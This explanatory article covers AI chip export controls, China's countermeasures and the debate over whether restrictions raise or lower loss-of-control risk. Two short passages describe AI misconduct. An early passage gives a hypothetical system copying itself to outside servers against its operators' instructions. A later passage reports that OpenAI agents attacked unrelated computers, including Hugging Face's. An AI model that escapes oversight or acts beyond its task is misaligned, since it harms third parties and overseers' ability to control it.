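# Effects of sanctions and export controls on AI safety and loss-of-control risk

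## The restrictions and the risks at stake

Governments use export controls and sanctions to limit who may buy, build or use artificial intelligence (AI). An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. A sanction limits dealings with named people, organisations or countries. Since October 2022 the United States has used such restrictions to keep the most capable AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. China has responded with controls on minerals that foreign manufacturers need. Most of the debate about these measures concerns trade and military power. A smaller body of writing is about whether they raise or lower the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, or that AI causes some other catastrophe.

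Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. The second condition distinguishes loss of control from an accident. Suppose a system copies itself to outside servers against its operators' instructions. If the operators find and delete the copies, the incident is an accident, possibly an expensive one, but the harm is limited and people are still in charge. If nobody can find or delete the copies and the system keeps acting in the world, people have lost control.

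Misuse is a different risk, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon. The two risks can overlap, since a reckless person might release a system that nobody can then stop. They are still worth separating because restrictions affect them differently. A chip ban that keeps a hostile army from training a model directly affects misuse. It affects loss of control less directly, because a system can escape its developer in any country, including the one that imposes the ban. The effect on loss of control depends on how the ban changes the pace of development, the number of developers near the frontier and the care they take.

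### What governments restrict

Chips come first, because a developer needs thousands of specialised processors to train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the American rules, rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (National Law Review, 2026). The doubling counts each multiplication and each addition separately. Counted this way, Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. Longer numbers slow the chip roughly in proportion, so the score is about the same whichever number format the maker advertises.

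Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. American companies make only part of this equipment, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims authority over goods made entirely abroad if American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the December 2024 version of the rule covers foreign tools that contain an American chip, and BIS presumes that all foreign tools do.

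Remote access means renting chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. A company in Shenzhen that cannot buy an H100 can still train a model on several hundred of them in Malaysia, and until November 2026 American rules did not clearly forbid this.

Governments can also restrict models. A control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, requires a licence to send them abroad. The United States adopted such a control in January 2025 and has since withdrawn it. Other restrictions limit who may use a model through its developer's own service. The June 2026 limits on foreign access to the models of Anthropic, an American developer, are an example.

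The last kind of restriction targets named organisations through the Entity List. Exports to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list need a licence, which BIS often refuses. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations in one day, most of them Chinese. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* says they were listed for work on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or for supporting Beijing's strategy of merging civilian and military technology. A listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name, so on 29 September 2025 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains that BIS suspended the change six weeks later, after trade talks with China, which made such purchases possible again. BIS (2025) set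 the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it granted an extension.

### The American measures since 2022

BIS released the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send China advanced chips or the equipment for making them, whether the buyer was military or civilian. The rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so a chipmaker could slow the connections and keep selling to China.

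BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole a year later. It dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without a density test, a buyer could combine many small chips to match a restricted one. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and revised the controls on chipmaking tools in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI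 chip.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and it contained the control on model weights. Most of its requirements were to take effect on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. No replacement came for the next eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes persistent doubt about which parts of the old guidance still applied.

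In December 2025, however, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licence applications, but would now judge them case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that the buyer screen out unauthorised remote users.

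*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and that none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the H200 to China. Policy over the past year has therefore permitted more chip exports than have taken place, so any assessment of the controls' effect needs to specify whether it means the written rules or the actual shipments.

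### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released the newest American measure in mid-November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November without waiting for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if the seller knows that the hardware is for a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so the rule covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese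 group. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the hardware is for such a data centre. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). For example, if a data centre in Malaysia lawfully buys chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. The rule also covers indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer with no Chinese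 ties of its own that rents computing power to train or supply a model for a Chinese client.

An H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them, or about 95 servers of eight chips each, exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which puts the threshold at about one megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 had pointed exporters towards data centres above 10 megawatts. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. The threshold looks odd given that the same department had approved 880,000 chips for direct sale to Chinese buyers a few months before.

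An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work among sites. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. Two such sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company provide 12,665,600 TPP together and need a licence, though neither would need one alone.

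BIS now also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because it sees a heightened risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies there are exempt if they have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent and the supplier reports its shipments to BIS every month.

That exemption does not apply to the data-centre provision, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so an American cloud company's data centre in Europe must comply with the provision like any other. The provision does exempt computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, but the supplier must report the arrangement. A system that generates new text, images or code does not qualify. The rule does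 not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting any amount of computing power in Texas.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS also maintains that some of this business was already illegal, because the October 2023 rule forbade exports to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. It invites those who did this to report themselves. Lawyers are sceptical, since BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over such services, which suggests that it did not think it already had that power. WilmerHale doubts that existing law covers every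 part of the new rule. A court challenge could therefore narrow the rule, although Congress may settle the matter first.

The same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which leaves American export rules with no control on model weights.

### Bills before Congress

Four bills would put parts of this policy into statute or go beyond it. By 4 December 2026 none had become law.

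Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing power, has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. The other three measures are closer to becoming law. Eastland, citing unnamed participants, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

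The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that tracks their location or otherwise monitors them. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, would have American officials negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, and restrict remote access. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the revised text as permanent. The wording is not final, and agreement among leaders does not guarantee passage. In 2025, Nvidia's lobbying, with White House support, got a comparable measure removed from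 the defence bill.

### China's countermeasures

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had called the three bills a threat to global supply chains when they first came up for inclusion in the defence bill. China can disrupt those chains too. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in high-performance magnets and other products. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October 2025 it added five more, along with battery materials and some processing technology, and claimed authority over goods made abroad from Chinese rare earths, much as the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods under its foreign direct product rule.

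China suspended the October measures for a year in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The April 2025 licences appear to remain in force, though the clearest statement of this comes from a small newsletter, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting to the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that this suspension ends on 27 January 2027 and that the ban on sales to American military users remains in place.

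China has also restricted its own purchases. During 2025 its regulators pressed domestic companies to avoid the weaker chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This can hardly be a complete ban today, since Eastland puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October 2026.

### What the rules are for

Very little in the official justifications concerns AI safety. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* traces the rules of 2022 and 2023 to the aim of countering China's military modernisation. BIS wrote that the rule of November 2026 would hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the rule's stated purpose as stopping foreign actors from using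 American computing power against US national security and foreign policy interests. Economic rivalry is also evident. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

The Diffusion Rule came closest to being a safety measure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as designed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and reward buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. But the rule was mainly concerned with misuse, and it never took full effect.

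Any effect the restrictions have on the probability of losing control of AI is a by-product. A government that restricts chips for military and commercial reasons will also relax the restrictions for such reasons, as the US government did when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries after trade talks. It has no particular reason to consider how either step affects the risk of losing control.

### An early statement of the question

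On 14 October 2022, a week after the first rule, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The post summarised an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen saw the rule as closing four chokepoints at once: the best chips, the software for designing them, the equipment for making them and the components of that equipment. Clare also listed what he did not know.

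On AI progress, he asked when, if ever, China would catch up, and whether the controls might eventually produce a powerful Chinese industry that did not depend on American suppliers. He could not tell whether the delay would last years or decades. He saw arguments that the controls could make war either more or less likely. Two economies that depend less on each other lose less by fighting, but if the danger is greatest when one great power overtakes another, postponing that moment could make war less likely. He also asked whether hostility over chips would harm cooperation on other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change. He was writing about catastrophic risk in general and did not single out loss of control.

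The replies covered most of the positions people still hold. A user called aogara expected a delay of a few years, but thought Washington could no longer use American chips as leverage for safety standards once China stopped relying on them. Geoffrey Miller thought the rule would convince Beijing that it was in an arms race and lead it to invest more. Charles He warned against reading any concern about transformative AI into the policy. When someone dismissed the matter as mostly noise for the long term, Thomas Kwa objected that the number of developers, their carefulness and the chance of conflict must all affect whether AI systems end up doing what people intend. He added that these factors push in opposite directions and did not claim to know their net effect.

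## The case that restrictions lower the risk

Thomas Kwa's point about how many developers there are and how careful they are is close to the centre of the case for restrictions. The full case has four premises.

1. Compute limits what a developer can build. "Frontier AI increasingly rewards scale", as Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee.
2. Restrictions keep rivals behind. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that because of the export controls China "can't scale this technology to the degree they normally can".
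3. A leader with a margin can slow down for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that with an extra year or two to work on the problem "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".
4. Fewer developers at the frontier means fewer chances of a fatal mistake, and makes an agreement among them easier. Supporters tend to assume this premise more often than they state it.

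Someone who supports the controls because they want an American lead for military reasons needs only the first two of the four claims. Only the third and fourth connect that lead to loss of control, and they are harder to defend.

### Compute limits what a developer can build

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations, and for years models have improved fairly predictably as that number has grown. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, says officials there were planning around scaling laws in 2021 and 2022, before most people outside the industry took them seriously. He saw a strong possibility, but no certainty, that the laws would keep holding, and he and his colleagues judged the controls worth having either way. The US government could also restrict the supply of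 chips, because five companies, all American or from allied countries, make most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools.

The obvious objection is that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model at the start of 2025, more than two years after the controls began. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to Congress that Chinese developers have less compute than their American competitors, so they look for algorithms and engineering methods that get more out of each chip.

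Amodei answered within days in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year for everybody, but developers put the savings into more capable models, so the developer with more chips still comes out ahead. McGuire replies that as frontier training runs grow, staying six months behind will take more and more compute. He estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China could lack the compute for a frontier training run of any reasonable length, unless the United States sells it a lot of chips.

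These replies seem sound on the question of which developers are ahead, but they are less convincing for a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model becomes hard to control once it can do a certain kind of research or hacking, and if the compute needed for that level keeps falling, a developer short of chips will get there too, only later. McGuire accepts a version of this. He worries about a small model on an ordinary computer that could do everything people now fear from the largest ones, and says he has no good answer. So the first premise supports the claim that restrictions delay the danger, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time.

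### Restrictions keep rivals behind

Smugglers carry chips into China, Chinese developers rent chips abroad, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) gives them some of the benefit of compute they don't have. McGuire concedes all of this. Earlier in 2026 he pointed out that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to use chips in foreign data centres, but they can still use those in American ones.

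McGuire replies that leaks call for better rules. He also sees some advantage in a rival renting computing power from an American cloud company, because the company can cut off a customer, while nobody can switch off a chip already installed in China. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that the company would know which customer to cut off, because a Chinese developer could easily hide behind a front company. McGuire agreed that it was complicated. He worries more about distillation, because a rival can learn more from American models as they improve.

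Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry and stop depending on foreign suppliers. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, answered it in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025. He thinks China decided to build that industry years ago, when the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and that there is almost no chance of stopping it. He says China's industrial policy is to buy a technology until domestic firms can make it, then push out the foreign supplier. Continued sales would therefore only help China until it can supply itself. He thinks people should ask instead where Chinese AI would be today if its engineers, who already have talent, capital and electricity, had also had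 the chips.

Supporters of chip sales say that selling chips to China would bind it into American supply chains. According to Analytics India Magazine, Amodei thinks this might be reasonable for telecoms equipment but not for AI, because AI is much more powerful. At Davos in January 2026, he said of the H200 sales, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

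Chhabra's answer depends on timing, because if China will eventually make its own chips, controls help only when the decisive developments in AI come first. He expected transformative capabilities within about three years. Anthropic told the Trump administration that the "strategic window" for export controls was now, because it thought powerful AI might emerge by 2027. Someone who expects such systems in the 2040s has much less reason to believe they will arrive before China makes its own chips.

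### A leader with a margin can slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this premise its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays about the future of AI. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which progress would become extremely fast and most of the danger would fall within a short period. He argued that a country only a couple of months ahead at that point would have to press on regardless of what its researchers found. A country with a lead of a year or two could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) while its rivals caught up somewhat. He put more weight on security at American laboratories than on chip rules, because he thought a rival who stole the models and research secrets would erase the lead.

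In January 2025, Amodei argued for chip restrictions mostly in terms of military power. If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, both it and the United States would soon have systems smarter than almost all humans. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a time. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposed that democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking tools for a few years and use the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended this later essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

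By September 2026 Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so they could use the extra time. He would spend it on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

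In the same essay, he asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and an American lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

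Former officials use almost the same phrase for a different purpose. Chhabra (2025) asked the Senate for "as large of a lead as possible", and McGuire calls this the "North Star" of American policy. McGuire's reasons concern battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the economy. Chhabra cites the Chinese military, which he says is planning operations against the United States. He points out that during the Cold War, Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union a fixed two generations behind. That idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse, and he thinks a real adversary calls for the Cold War policy.

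These are reasons to have a lead and keep it, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei want one partly so that it can be used up on safety. Each month a government uses this way shortens its military lead by a month, so someone who values the lead for security will find a reason not to use it for safety just when the third premise says the government should. At least one plan included no slowdown for safety. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI laboratory, whom he does not name, telling him two or three years earlier that the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, because by then the race would be over.

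Another difficulty is that even a comfortable lead over China does not ease competition between American developers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. He proposes a separate step in which companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments because competition law may forbid some of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. By his account, chip controls make a slowdown safer for the United States to attempt, but other measures are needed to bring it about. Whether developers with a lead have used it to improve safety is a separate, factual question.

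### How strict controls and a slowdown might fit together

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If the controls widen that lead, they permit a longer slowdown. This would explain why he asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead, a combination that *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) criticizes as contradictory.

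At best, however, the American lead may only just cover the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the most detailed attempt at the calculation, using figures from two research organisations. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop export control evasion and distillation. Even then, using the time Amodei wants would leave little or no lead at the end.

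American companies might be able to delay new models for testing without losing much of their lead over Chinese developers. They have about 16 times as much compute, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about six months shorter, which the institute attributes to distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the six-month figure is thin, and Chinese developers also follow in other ways, such as buying training data cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price. But if a good part of Chinese progress does come from following American companies, holding each new American model back for six months would also leave Chinese developers without new models to learn from for six months, and the gap might hardly change.

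Cuts in compute might also set developers back less than it seems. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each of the four doublings is worth the same, an American developer that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about three months. This estimate is rough, and it would be too low if AI systems that do their own research made compute much more valuable than it has been. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

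But the two routes conflict, which their supporters seldom mention. If American companies stop distillation, their lead grows, but Chinese progress no longer depends on theirs, so every month of slowdown shortens the lead by a full month. If they fail, the lead stays small, but a slowdown shortens it by less because Chinese progress slows too.

### Fewer developers, fewer mistakes

The fourth premise rests partly on simple probability. Suppose each developer at the frontier has a 2 per cent chance of making an irreversible mistake, and that the chances are independent. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 6 per cent for three developers and 18 per cent for ten. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and independence is too strong an assumption, since developers who use the same methods probably share the same blind spots. Even so, each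 extra developer adds some risk, and a careless one adds more. Agreements also get harder as the number of developers grows, because there are more pairs that have to trust or monitor each other. Three developers make three pairs, and ten make 45.

This matters most in practice for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Mallaby gives the example of a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies cut off their access, which nobody could have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded copy. That was misuse, but a system outside human control would present the same problem, with copies on machines that no single company can reach. According to McGuire, the best open-weight models now come from China, so anyone worried about them should first want to constrain Chinese developers.

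The most direct evidence against the premise is that the accidents have happened at American developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Export controls do not reduce the number of American developers. Amodei replies that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He may be right about the Chinese projects, but "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with his own account of the summer. Bauschard finds another inconsistency in Amodei's warning that AI might escape human control, because when Amodei discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it.

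A better reply is that the US government can regulate a developer in San Francisco but not one in Hangzhou. Controls would hold back the developers the government cannot regulate while legislation dealt with the rest, though this works only if the legislation passes. The argument fits Amodei's proposals, although he does not put it this way.

Mallaby objects that in 2022 the United States could have treated China as a partner in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, but could hardly do so while cutting off China's chips. McGuire says he and his colleagues considered and rejected that approach. They did not expect China to cooperate in good faith because, he believes, its leaders see arms control as a trick that helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union. He thinks narrow cooperation can survive rivalry anyway, as when American and Soviet officials quietly worked together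 on locks that stop a thief from arming a nuclear weapon. Anthropic goes further and expects a large lead to help its safety discussions with Chinese experts. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which makes agreement a question of bargaining power.

### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic is the most prominent company to argue this way, and it would profit from much of what it asks for. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that it has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Stan quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. A chip ban holds those competitors back. It may also leave more chips for American buyers, and McGuire says every American AI company is short of them. Even the slowdown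 need not hurt Anthropic. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though that is easier for a leading company to say.

Some of Anthropic's decisions do cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies wherever they were based. Chhabra gave national security as a reason, but he also mentioned that Chinese firms could use Anthropic's models to build products that compete with American ones. Companies that oppose the restrictions have commercial interests too, especially Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips.

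All of this is a reason to look hardest wherever safety arguments and commercial interests favor the same conclusion. One example is the claim that Chinese developers are the careless ones, for which Amodei has offered the least evidence. None of this shows that any of the four premises is false, and Karpf is prepared to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine.

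## The case that restrictions raise the risk

Critics of the restrictions think that cutting off China's chips changes how both countries behave. In their view, Chinese leaders may conclude that they are in a race, American politicians get a reason to drop safety rules, researchers on both sides become more secretive, and China builds a chip supply that no outsider can influence. Any of these could make loss of control more likely, even if the restrictions also slow Chinese developers down. However, the academic work closest to this case is mostly about racing in general and contains very little about export controls.

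### The argument against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a country as racing if its AI policy mainly aims to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. A racing country avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Chip controls can be part of such a race, but a government could also restrict chips while regulating its own companies strictly. *Against racing to AGI* does not argue for or against export controls, and it mentions economic sanctions only as a possible penalty for a country that breaks an agreement on AI.

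People who make this case worry about loss of control mostly because racing speeds up AI development, which raises the risk even for the winner. If racing doubled the pace of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one arrived. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and a bad result is only useful if the developer can stop without falling too far behind.

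The authors express their disagreement with supporters of racing as payoffs to each country. Higher numbers are better, and only the order matters.

| Outcome for a country | View that favours racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

On the view that favours racing, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper lowers the value of a race between two countries because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone on the grounds that a lead probably would not bring lasting dominance. It raises the value of mutual restraint because cooperation could reduce the risks further. With these new values, racing is better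 only for a country that expects the other to race. If the other races with probability *p*, restraint is worth 5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so restraint is better as long as *p* is below two thirds. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold is not meaningful, but any numbers with the same ranking would produce one.

This matters for chip controls, although the authors do not make the connection. In a prisoner's dilemma, controls cannot provoke China into racing, because China would race anyway. If the authors are right, China's choice instead depends on what it expects the United States to do, and a chip ban could change that expectation.

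Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, extend the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see three dangers for the United States in a race with China: it could lose, the competition could lead to war, or people could lose control of the technology. A race would leave less time for alignment, draw money and people away from safety research and give developers a reason to loosen restraints. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

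On American chip controls, the paper says only that repeated loosening, such as the permission to sell H200s, suggests that the United States has not consistently been racing. By the same reasoning, tight controls would suggest racing, but the paper does not claim that the controls have made China race. It came out in October 2026, a month before BIS tightened its rules on remote access, so this evidence of American restraint is now weaker.

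### Whether the controls have provoked China

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, who writes about Chinese technology policy, argues that export controls are now producing the AI race that Washington fears. He traces the controls partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI development by controlling hardware. Researchers first discussed this as a way to keep anyone from misusing AI, but Triolo says the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. American officials also came to believe that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, and they built policies on this belief.

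He expects that neither government will know how close the other is to AGI. Each might then give one or two companies most of its compute and treat the other side's chosen companies as targets. He also fears Chinese action against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which the United States takes harsher measures and a cornered China looks for leverage.

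Supporters of the controls reply that the rivalry would exist without them. *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025) calls the chip rules a response to Chinese laws that make companies share data with the state, and to a military build-up that uses AI. The dates partly support this account. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling a Politburo meeting in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The 2022 controls cannot have created China's ambition to lead in AI, although that ambition is not the same as a race to AGI.

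It is doubtful that China is racing even now. Rendall and colleagues write that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", at least judging by its public statements and actions. Much of the evidence appears in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim on how technology companies have shaped the idea of a race. Yi-Ling Lu also set out much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

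Lu points out that Chinese planners did not mention AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, their most comprehensive AI strategy, which aims to spread AI applications through the economy. In the five-year plan of March 2026 they promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The government also has not concentrated the country's compute in a few projects, which Triolo fears it might do and Lu considers necessary for any serious state effort. A secret programme would not show up in public plans, though one on the American scale would be hard to hide.

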